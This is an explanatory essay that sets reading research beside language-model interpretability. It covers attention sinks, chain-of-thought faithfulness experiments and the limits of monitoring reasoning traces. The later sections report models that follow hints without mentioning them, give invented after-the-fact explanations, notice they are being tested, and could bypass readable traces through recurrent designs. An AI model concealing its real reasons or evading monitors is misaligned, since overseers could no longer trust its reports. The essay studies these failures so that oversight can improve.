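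A 2010 experiment recorded readers' eye movements during real mind-wandering. Four undergraduates read the whole of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* over 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. They pressed a key whenever they noticed that their minds had wandered, and every few minutes they answered a prompt about whether they had been thinking about something else. They reported mind-wandering 90 times on their own and in response to 53 of the 606 prompts.

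Readers looked at words for longer in the 10 seconds to two minutes before they noticed their minds wandering than when they were reading attentively. In this case, longer looks were a sign of shallower processing.

Readers' fixations also seemed to depend less on the words when their minds wandered. In attentive reading, both the length and the frequency of a word predicted gaze duration over a 10-second window. In the 10 seconds before readers caught themselves wandering, neither predicted it reliably. But the experiment had 553 stretches of attentive reading and only 90 of self-caught wandering, so an effect of the same size would have been harder to detect during wandering. Over windows of 30 seconds or more, an effect of length or frequency reappeared, and it was at least as large as in attentive reading. The readers may have been following the text for part of that time.

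### Two measures out of eleven

With four readers, a result can easily depend on who took part. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 datasets, including this one, and compared attentive with wandering reading on 11 measures. The table shows six of them. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation in attentive reading, and it is positive when the measure was higher in attentive reading.

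| Measure | Datasets | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words skipped | 7 | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.07 |
| Fixations per word | 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 to 1.50 |
| Average fixation duration | 6 | −0.41 | −0.92 to 0.11 |
| First-fixation duration | 6 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| Gaze duration | 8 | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 |
| Total viewing time per word | 7 | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.24 |

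When their minds wandered, readers skipped more words and made fewer fixations per word. These are the only two effects whose intervals exclude zero. Fixations may also have been longer on average, as in the 2010 experiment, but the datasets were too few and too varied to be sure.

To see what these effect sizes mean in practice, suppose a researcher has one record of attentive reading and one of wandering, and guesses that the record with more fixations per word is the attentive one. If both kinds of reading follow normal distributions with the same variance, then

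chance of guessing correctly = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. For fixations per word, the chance is 74%. For gaze duration it is 51%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Skipping is a proportion, so its effect size is on a different scale and the formula does not apply. An effect of that size would correspond, for example, to a rise from 30% of words skipped to 41%.

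The 74% figure is weakly supported. Its confidence interval runs from 58% to 86%, and results varied widely across the four datasets behind it. Two of the datasets come from a study of children in which expert raters decided who was mind wandering by looking at plots of their eye movements, so the groups' eye movements would be expected to differ. A third dataset counted readers as mind wandering when they overlooked errors in the text, and only the fourth relied on readers' own reports.

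Mézière and colleagues also looked more closely at their own data from 56 Finnish readers of a novel. The readers' usual tendencies to skip common words and short words were weaker when they reported having been off task. On the statistical model's scale, the effect of word frequency fell from 0.40 to 0.36 and that of word length from 0.57 to 0.49. When off task, readers were also less likely to go back to a long word they had skipped.

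So sensitivity to the words may reveal more about processing than the amount of looking does. A gaze of 280 milliseconds is just as likely in either state, but someone who looks equally long at rare and common words is probably not recognizing them in the usual way. But too few studies reported sensitivity for the meta-analysis to include it, and among the Finnish readers sensitivity fell by only about a tenth for word frequency and a seventh for word length. Sensitivity also has to be estimated over many words, so it can't show whether a reader processed any particular one.

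### Why attention needs somewhere to go

In many language models, most of the attention goes to the first token, whatever the text is about. Researchers call a position that draws attention this way an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to the first token in Llama 405B, a large model from Meta. This token is usually a marker for the start of the text, which is the same in every prompt.

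Attention sinks arise partly because softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Giving every token a low score doesn't change this, because only the differences between scores matter. Three tokens with scores of 0 get a third of the attention each, and so do three tokens with scores of −10. If the text contained nothing relevant to a head, the head would still copy a blend of irrelevant tokens unless most of its attention went to a token that adds little to its output.

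In an invented example, a head that attends to apostrophes reaches the end of "The exhausted steward". The phrase has no apostrophe, so all three words score 0. The start token scores 4, and since e⁴ is about 54.6, its weight is 54.6 / (54.6 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.95.

| Token | Weight without the start token | Weight with it | Length of value vector | Weight × length, with the start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
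| Start token | none | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The | 0.33 | 0.017 | 2 | 0.03 |
| exhausted | 0.33 | 0.017 | 2 | 0.03 |
| steward | 0.33 | 0.017 | 2 | 0.03 |

The start token reduces the maximum length of the vector the head can add from 2 to about 0.12, which effectively switches the head off. The start token takes 95% of the attention but supplies about 15% of the total in the last column.

Barbero and colleagues describe a real head of this kind in Gemma 7B, a smaller model from Google. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. Of the value vectors they measured, the start token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

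The head in the example is doing almost nothing, but an attention map wouldn't show this if it left out the start token and scaled up the remaining weights to add up to 1. Each word would then have a weight of 0.33, and the head would appear to attend evenly to the whole phrase.

### Weighting attention by what it carries

A better correction is to include the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure how much position j contributes to a head's output at position i by multiplying the attention weight by the length of the vector that it applies to:

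contribution of j = αᵢⱼ × ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the activation at position j, and f(xⱼ) is the value vector converted to fit the residual stream.

"Attention Is Not Only a Weight" analyzed BERT, an older model that predicts missing words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT put large attention weights on punctuation and on the separator tokens that mark where a passage ends, but these tokens contributed little once the lengths of their vectors were taken into account. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), while ordinary tokens showed almost no relation (−0.06). This would explain an earlier finding that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

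The measure also showed an effect of word frequency that was mostly hidden in the attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06, or 0.28 without the special tokens, full stops and commas. Human readers look longer at rare words, but a researcher who expected a similar effect in BERT would have found little sign of it in the weights.

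Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a German-to-English translation system to match each English word with a German one. Matches chosen by contribution agreed better with an outside reference set than matches chosen by weight.

Even this measure covers only a head's output. Two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and later layers may not use what the head adds. A large contribution therefore does not show that the information affected the answer, though a tiny one is good evidence that little information moved.

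### What attention sinks do

The first token suits this role because of its position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to it, while it cannot draw on any other token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the first attention layer marks the first token, and a small set of neurons then makes its activation vector extremely long. The value vector that a head computes from this activation can still be short.

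The sinks can remain without these huge activations, however. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) removed the activations by adjusting the value vectors, and the sinks were still there.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep the activations at different positions distinct. Each attention layer blends information from several tokens, and in a deep model repeated blending could make the positions too similar. To test this, they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. Removing it may also disrupt a model trained with it, so the experiment probably overstates how much the sink itself limits the spread. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, which they found in the Llama 3.1 family.

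Some attention sinks do carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that transformers that process images have two kinds of sink, which look the same on an attention map. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so the heads that attended to them added almost nothing. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had vectors of ordinary length and sent nearly the same information to every position.

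They then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the model's final activations. Setting an empty sink's value vector to zero made hardly any difference, as expected. But giving it an ordinary value vector, or preventing heads from attending to it, disrupted the activations. The attention weight on an empty sink therefore matters even though almost no information moves, because it keeps the head's output small.

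Left-to-right language models may differ from image models here. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes the output. But the first token cannot attend to later ones, so if it is the sink, that information would have to be the same for every prompt that starts with the same token.

### Letting a head attend to less

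If sinks exist because heads must assign all their attention, a head that could assign less should not need one. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current activation. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. With one gate shared by all heads, it fell only to 30.1%, as expected if heads use the sink to switch off individually.

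Another approach adds a learned number b to the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token with no value vector. The weights on the real tokens can then add up to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary weights by a gate:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(b − L)), where L = ln(Σ e^score)

In the apostrophe example, L is ln 3, or about 1.10. If b is 4, the gate is 0.052, so each word's ordinary weight of 0.33 becomes 0.017, the same as with the start token. A sink with a value vector of zero has the same effect as a gate.

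Some widely used models already have gates. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses them in the quarter of its layers that have full attention. The controlled evidence comes only from models with up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Even with a gate, attention weights can mislead when read on their own. When the gate acts on the head's output, the weights still add up to 1, and a weight of 0.9 on "steward" means very little if the gate is 0.01. Gating may also shift work elsewhere. In Fesser and colleagues' image models, it eliminated the empty sinks but increased the number of sinks that broadcast shared information.

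### Reasoning steps that make no difference

No rule like the softmax forces a model to write useless steps in a reasoning trace. Researchers test whether steps matter by removing or corrupting them and checking whether the answer changes.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks each. They asked each model to think step by step, then deleted one sentence of its reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. They also tried each sentence on its own. The table shows results for five of the models on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive or negative and solving school maths problems.

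| Model | Reviews: deleting a sentence changes the answer | Reviews: one sentence gives the same answer | Maths: deleting a sentence changes the answer | Maths: one sentence gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
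| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

For most models, removing a single reasoning step rarely changed the answer. On 486 medical questions, deleting one sentence of Claude Opus's reasoning changed its answer only 1.7% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that matter. They call it "scaffolding" when it improves accuracy although no single step matters much. DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning was scaffolding in maths, where writing out steps raised its accuracy by 55 percentage points.

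They conclude that o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models reason genuinely, because so many of their steps seem necessary. The figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. The test prompt still contained the film review, and there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have matched the original answer about half the time. The match rate was 1.6%, so many replies probably contained no answer the scoring program could read, which would count as a changed answer.

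Unreadable replies can only make steps look more necessary, so they do not explain the low figures for the other models. Those figures could be low because the original question stays in the prompt, which lets a model solve it again and ignore the gap in the reasoning. The figures also cover only sentences deleted from the visible response, not any hidden reasoning before it.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, damaged steps instead of deleting them. For example, they changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32" and cut off everything after it. They then measured the model's margin, which is how strongly it favours the right answer over the best wrong one:

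score = 100 × (margin with intact reasoning − margin with damaged reasoning) / |margin with intact reasoning|

The score is 75 if damage reduces the margin from 4 to 1, and −50 if the margin rises from 4 to 6. The table gives the average scores of three small models on maths and on logic puzzles about invented creatures, with 100 problems per task. All three models got at least 99% of these problems right when their reasoning was intact.

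| Model | Maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Gemma favoured the right answer to the logic puzzles more strongly when its reasoning text was damaged, so it clearly did not need the text intact. But a score of −52.5 is a large effect, so the text was influencing the model, even if unhelpfully.

The high maths scores are ambiguous because Ye and colleagues gave the model a wrong number and also cut off the rest of the calculation. Either change could have reduced the margin. They acknowledge that low scores are ambiguous too, since the model may have ignored the damaged step or the earlier steps may already have been enough.

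They also report that damage usually has its greatest effect 70 to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and suggest that later steps contribute little. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on the logic puzzles, however, the effect was greatest at the last step.

### Unnecessary steps that a model may have used

A model can use a step that it could have done without. One of the maths problems is about a woman who sells the eggs her ducks lay. The reasoning has two steps:

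1. She sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs a day.
2. She makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.

Deleting the first step doesn't change the answer, because the second step still contains both the 9 and the final answer. Deleting the second doesn't change it either, because the model can easily double 9. By the deletion test, neither step is necessary, but the model may well have read the 9 from the first step when it wrote the second. Similarly, people can usually follow a sentence with one word blanked out, but that doesn't mean they ignore the word when it is there.

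Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out. They argue that if the reasoning contains k independent routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself, deleting one step can disrupt at most one route in k, so at most 1/k of the steps matter. For GPT-5.4 on film reviews, 0.1% of the steps mattered, and they conclude that the model would need an absurd number of separate routes, at least 1,000.

The argument doesn't work. If the share is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1,000, but it could be 2. Two routes are enough to bring the share to zero, because when one is broken the other still gives the answer. If one sentence says that "slow" is a criticism and another says that the tone is negative, a model can lose either and still classify the review as negative.

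Another of their experiments gives some support to the redundancy explanation. They wrote 100 reviews with a single clue to the verdict and 100 with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time with single clues and 35% with conflicting ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2's answer 8% and 28% of the time. The same models seem to use their steps when the steps conflict. But mixed reviews are also harder to judge, so almost any change to the prompt might change the answer.

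The experiments by Cox and colleagues also suggest that reasoning a model does not need can still affect its answers. The models usually kept their answers when they had no reasoning at all, but misleading reasoning often changed those answers.

A low score on a deletion test shows that the model could have reached the same answer without the deleted step. To show that the model did not use the step, researchers would also have to delete every other statement of the same information, and replace the step with a false one to see whether the answer changes to match.

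### Traces that have nothing to do with the problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and trained some models on reasoning that was irrelevant from the start. The models, with about 380 million parameters, learned to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. One group learned from the solutions alone. A second also learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. For a third, the researchers shuffled these traces so that each maze came with the search steps for a different maze.

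A* follows exact rules, so a program can check every step of a trace, as it can't with reasoning in ordinary English. The table shows the results of training on 500,000 mazes without loops.

| Training data | Correct paths, same type of maze | Valid traces among correct paths | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | none written | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
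| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on irrelevant traces did slightly better than the one trained on correct traces, and far better than the one trained without traces. After further training that rewarded only correct paths, its accuracy rose to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces. The first model's traces remained invalid throughout.

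The irrelevant traces had no connection to the mazes they were paired with in training, so they can't have helped by describing the search. A model that learned to imitate them would write text that reveals nothing about the maze it is solving. The extra tokens may help because each one gives the model another pass through its layers, and the activations at those positions can hold information about the maze. Learning to predict the traces may also have made training more effective. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

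*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests treating the tokens of any reasoning trace as a way of carrying a computation from one step to the next, whatever the words mean in English. Such a trace would have plenty of processing behind it, but it would mislead a person who read it as an explanation of that processing.

These models are tiny and were trained only on mazes, so they show what is possible rather than what large models do. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. Even so, they claim only that a trace need not have a meaning people can interpret, and accept that some traces may have one.

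They also checked whether the model trained on correct traces wrote more for harder mazes, measuring difficulty by the number of steps A* needs. On the familiar type of maze, the rank correlation between difficulty and trace length was 0.98. On an unfamiliar type, the model solved none of the mazes and still produced long traces, but the correlation fell to 0.02, so trace length was almost unrelated to difficulty.

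## Processing that leaves no visible signal

When a reader skips a word, the eye-movement record contains no fixation time for it. Readers skip most function words, such as "the" and "of", and skip any word more often when context makes it predictable, so the skipped words are mostly easy ones.

The E-Z Reader model is one explanation of how readers can identify a word without landing on it. Its familiarity check takes 104 milliseconds for a rare word but only about 65 for "the", which occurs some 70,000 times per million words. (Both figures exclude the delay caused by blur at the edge of vision.) If the check finishes while the reader can still cancel the planned movement to that word, the eyes go to the word after it instead. In this model, a planned skip means the reader had already begun to recognize the word.

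However, readers can skip a word after recognizing it only shallowly. In 2013, Bernhard Angele and Keith Rayner used the boundary technique to show "the" where the sentence needed a short verb. Readers often skipped it anyway, apparently recognizing the three letters without checking whether an article fitted the sentence. Researchers therefore can't tell from a missing fixation whether the reader fully identified a word, partly identified it or guessed it.

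Easy words can also matter a great deal. "Not" has only three letters, but a reader who misses it gets the opposite meaning.

### Gazes during a search of memory

When someone tries to remember a fact, their eyes keep moving even though the fact, unlike a skipped word, is not on the page. *Eye Movements Do Not Reflect Retrieval Processes* (Anderson, Bothell and Douglass, 2004) tested whether those movements show what the person is retrieving.

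Participants learned facts about people and locations, such as "The lawyer is in the park." Some people and places appeared in several facts and others in few. Psychologists call the number of facts about a person or place its fan, and facts with a high fan take longer to retrieve. In a later recognition test, participants looked at high-fan facts more often and for longer each time.

The effect of fan on gaze duration was the same whether people were looking at the person or the location. If people looked at "lawyer" while searching their memory for facts about the lawyer, the lawyer's fan should have mattered most while they were looking at that word. The order in which they looked at the person and the location also had no relation to which one's fan had the larger effect.

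Anderson and colleagues could fit the gaze durations with a model in which retrieval runs independently of eye movements. In that model, hard facts get more and longer gazes only because the whole search takes longer. Suppose, for example, that the eyes switch between the two words every 400 milliseconds until the person answers. If the person answers after 600 milliseconds, the gazes last 400 and 200 milliseconds, an average of 300. If the person answers after 1,000 milliseconds, they last 400, 400 and 200, an average of 333. The slower fact has more gazes and a longer average, even though the eyes switched at the same fixed interval.

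Total looking time therefore indicated fairly well how hard a fact was to retrieve, but eye position at a given moment didn't show what the person was retrieving. The second conclusion rests partly on a null result, so the study may have missed a weak link. The task also differed from ordinary reading, where each new word gives the reader new information.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

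A reasoning trace can likewise omit something that affected the answer. In one early test that showed this, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put example questions in the prompt and reordered the options so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question. Their explanations never mentioned the order of the options, and they gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

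The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes what this design can establish. On the simplest view of a trace, the question affects the answer only through the trace. If a feature of the prompt changes the answer but appears in none of the traces, it seems to have affected the answer by some other route. This is good evidence against the simplest view, but it does not show that the trace had no effect.

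GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 predate models trained to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of these newer models by adding a suggested answer to the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports much higher rates for 12 open-weight reasoning models, based on 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. The share for "both" is the remainder after subtracting the other shares.

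| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning trace | 55.4% |
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

By these figures, nearly 88% of traces contained an acknowledgement of the hint. This is higher than the 25% and 39% from 2025, but the difference may come from the models, the hints or the rules for counting an acknowledgement, so it doesn't show that traces have become more complete. Comparing traces with answers is more reliable because both come from the same cases. Someone who saw only the answers, as most users of the leading models do, would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases.

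Omissions also occur without planted hints, which are an artificial test. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. Arcuschin and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the models were biased towards yes or no in ways their arguments didn't reveal. The rate was as high as 13% for one production model, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning turned on. These rates count only biases strong enough to produce a contradiction, so they don't measure how often traces omit something in general.

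Traces can also leave out a correction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the right perimeter. Some computation must have produced the 13, but that computation doesn't appear in the written steps.

### Reasoning that researchers put into the trace

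In all these cases, something outside the trace affected the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the opposite case, where the reason for an answer is in the trace, to see whether the model reports it afterwards.

The researchers used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the reasoning trace that gave a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The model continued the trace and wrote its list. Three models answered each request 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each kind of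 reason, for a total of 45,000 lists.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the missing item. They counted a reply as an acknowledgement only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the expected item, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
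| Lists with the expected item, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies that acknowledged the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies that acknowledged the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentences clearly changed the lists. When asked why, the models mostly gave other explanations, for instance that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention. Anyone who had read the trace would have known the real reason, so these results are evidence against relying on a model's later explanations, but they don't show that the trace was incomplete.

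The acknowledgement rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question when the item was missing, but they also report asking it after all 30,000 lists with an insertion. If they asked every time, some questions were about omissions that hadn't happened. DeepSeek-R1 left out the expected item in only 56.4% of lists after a plausible reason, so its acknowledgement rate when the item was missing could be as high as 63% (35.3 / 56.4). For extreme reasons, the same correction would raise its rate only from 5% to 7%.

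Another possible explanation is that the models could no longer read the inserted text when they replied. The text was available in at least one case, though, because the reply described an irrational instruction about Einstein in the model's private reasoning.

### Incompleteness or unfaithfulness

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that a reasoning trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The case against sufficiency has two premises and a conclusion:

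1. A trace is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose everything relevant that caused the answer.
2. Traces often fail on one or more of these counts, as with unmentioned hints and silent corrections.
3. A trace therefore can't show how a model reached its answer unless someone checks it by other means.

The claim that traces aren't necessary is easier to accept, since researchers can study an answer by changing the model's activations. Barez and colleagues want such tests to support any explanation that people rely on. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using reasoning traces treated the traces as a way to interpret models.

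Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reject the first premise's requirement that a trace be complete. A transformer computes many things in parallel, and a trace must leave some out because it is a single sequence of words. On their view, a trace that omits a hint may still be faithful, as long as what it does contain matches the computation.

The two sides are closer on this point than they seem. Barez and colleagues say that they don't read the completeness requirement too strictly, and that a trace can omit much of the internal computation and still be useful for a particular task. The two sides disagree about whether leaving out a hint is acceptable. In these experiments, researchers count only cases where the hint changed the answer, so it is hard to treat the hint as a detail that a summary could drop, even if the rest of the trace is accurate.

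Zaman and Srivastava also challenge the evidence for the second premise. In an earlier version of their paper, they tested three small models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that contained hints. The hints attributed the suggested answer to a Stanford professor, placed it in the prompt's metadata, or marked it with the black squares also used in the example questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, at least 80% of traces did not mention the hint.

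They then sampled each question 128 times and kept the attempts where the model switched to the hinted answer. From these, they calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, the measure rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other two hints, more sampling made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rise as a sign of incompleteness and a flat line as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

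That interpretation is doubtful. Suppose 20 attempts follow the hint and only 2 of them mention it. Then faithful@1 is 0.10, but faithful@16 is 1 − 153 / 4,845, or 0.97. The measure rises with the number of samples whenever some traces mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason for the omissions. A high value shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that the other 18 traces omitted it for lack of space, since drawing more samples doesn't make any one trace longer. Also, someone checking a model's work usually has only the trace that led to the answer.

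Their stronger evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides a hint's effect on the answer into a direct effect and an indirect effect through the trace. In an invented example, a model gives option B a probability of 0.10 when it has no hint and its original trace. Adding a hint for B but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 0.35, so the direct effect is 0.25. Removing the hint but using the trace the model wrote with it gives a probability of 0.30, so the indirect effect is 0.20.

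With the professor hint, the indirect effect, through the trace, was reliably above zero for every model and task, so the traces influenced the answers even though none of them mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, while the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. A trace can influence the answer by presenting invented arguments for B, which mislead readers who don't know that the model favoured B because of a professor.

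The published version of the paper adds reasoning models and makes the more modest claim that a trace isn't proven unfaithful just because it lacks hint words. That claim is right, and Barez and colleagues could accept it without giving up their conclusion. Both papers recommend checking traces with causal tests.

### What a model could have put into words

An omission from a reasoning trace might mean that the model had information it could have reported but didn't, or that the information affected the answer through processing the model can't put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a way to look for information that a model could report.

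Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes. For each layer ℓ, they calculate a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 varied texts. Multiplying an activation by this matrix, and then converting the result to scores for tokens as the model does after its last layer, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

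An activation can lead to a word in one context for reasons unrelated to a general ability to report it. Averaging over many contexts shows which words the activation tends to promote wherever it occurs.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed words such as "thoughts", and also "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In tests of the model's behaviour, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had registered that the situation was a test.

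Only a few of these word-related directions were strongly active at once, and most of what the model represented lay outside them. When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This supports the idea that the model can report a small part of its processing, while a larger part runs automatically. Even a model that wrote down everything it could report would therefore leave out most of its computation.

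Some of the unmentioned hints may belong to the reportable set. Zaman and Srivastava applied the logit lens, an older and simpler relative of the Jacobian lens, to traces that never mentioned the professor. Hint-related words ranked among the top five readings at some positions, often near the word "answer", after words like "however", or at the start of a numbered step. Zaman and Srivastava selected positions where hint-related words appeared, so the result shows that information about the hint was sometimes present, but not how much it contributed to the answer.

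A word's absence from these readings would be weaker evidence than its presence, because the Jacobian lens detects only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The researchers describe the lens as giving an approximate and incomplete picture of what a model can report.

### Why hard problems may have to be written out

Much of reading does show up in eye movements, because limited vision forces readers to look directly at most longer words. Some researchers argue that a limit on computation has a similar effect on language models. A model can follow an easy hint without mentioning it, but a long chain of reasoning won't fit into the computation for one token, so the model has to write some of it down.

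The argument depends on the fact that information moves only upwards through a transformer's layers. An attention head can pass information from one position to a later one, but that information can't return to an earlier layer unless the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next step. Extra positions therefore let a model do more computation in parallel, but without written tokens they don't let it do more steps in sequence.

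Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations that doesn't pass through something a person could interpret, such as a written token. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at the same time, then two pairs of the results, then the last two.

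The calculated depth of Google's Gemma 3 27B is at most 11,662 steps at the maximum text length, and that of the 1B version is at most 4,490. Text length has little effect, since the formula for the 27B model is 11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens), so doubling the text adds only 20 steps.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a study from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

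depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in each activation, and S is the number of tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 8,192 entries and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. By their calculations, no open reasoning model has a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years.

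Other designs could remove the limit. Some experimental models feed an activation back into the first layer instead of a written token. Depth then grows with each such step, so 1,000 steps in the invented model would give a depth of about 5 million without producing any readable text. The necessity argument therefore applies to a type of architecture, not to language models in general.

Researchers also can't tell from a depth limit alone which problems exceed it. Several thousand simple operations in a row may be enough for a good deal of reasoning, depending on how well the model uses them. Researchers have to test a model to find out what it needs to write down.

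### Easy and hard hints

One test uses hints that differ in difficulty. An easy hint states the answer. A hard hint might say that the answer is option number 1 + (37 × 14 mod 4), where "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. To follow it, the model has to work out that 37 × 14 is 518, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to the third option. If the model can't do this in one pass, it can follow the hint only by writing out the calculation, where an observer can see it.

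Emmons and colleagues found this pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the test on eleven models from six families. It used science questions that each model could usually answer, with hints that pointed to a wrong option. Its main measure is the share of questions where the model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus the share where it chose the same option without a hint.

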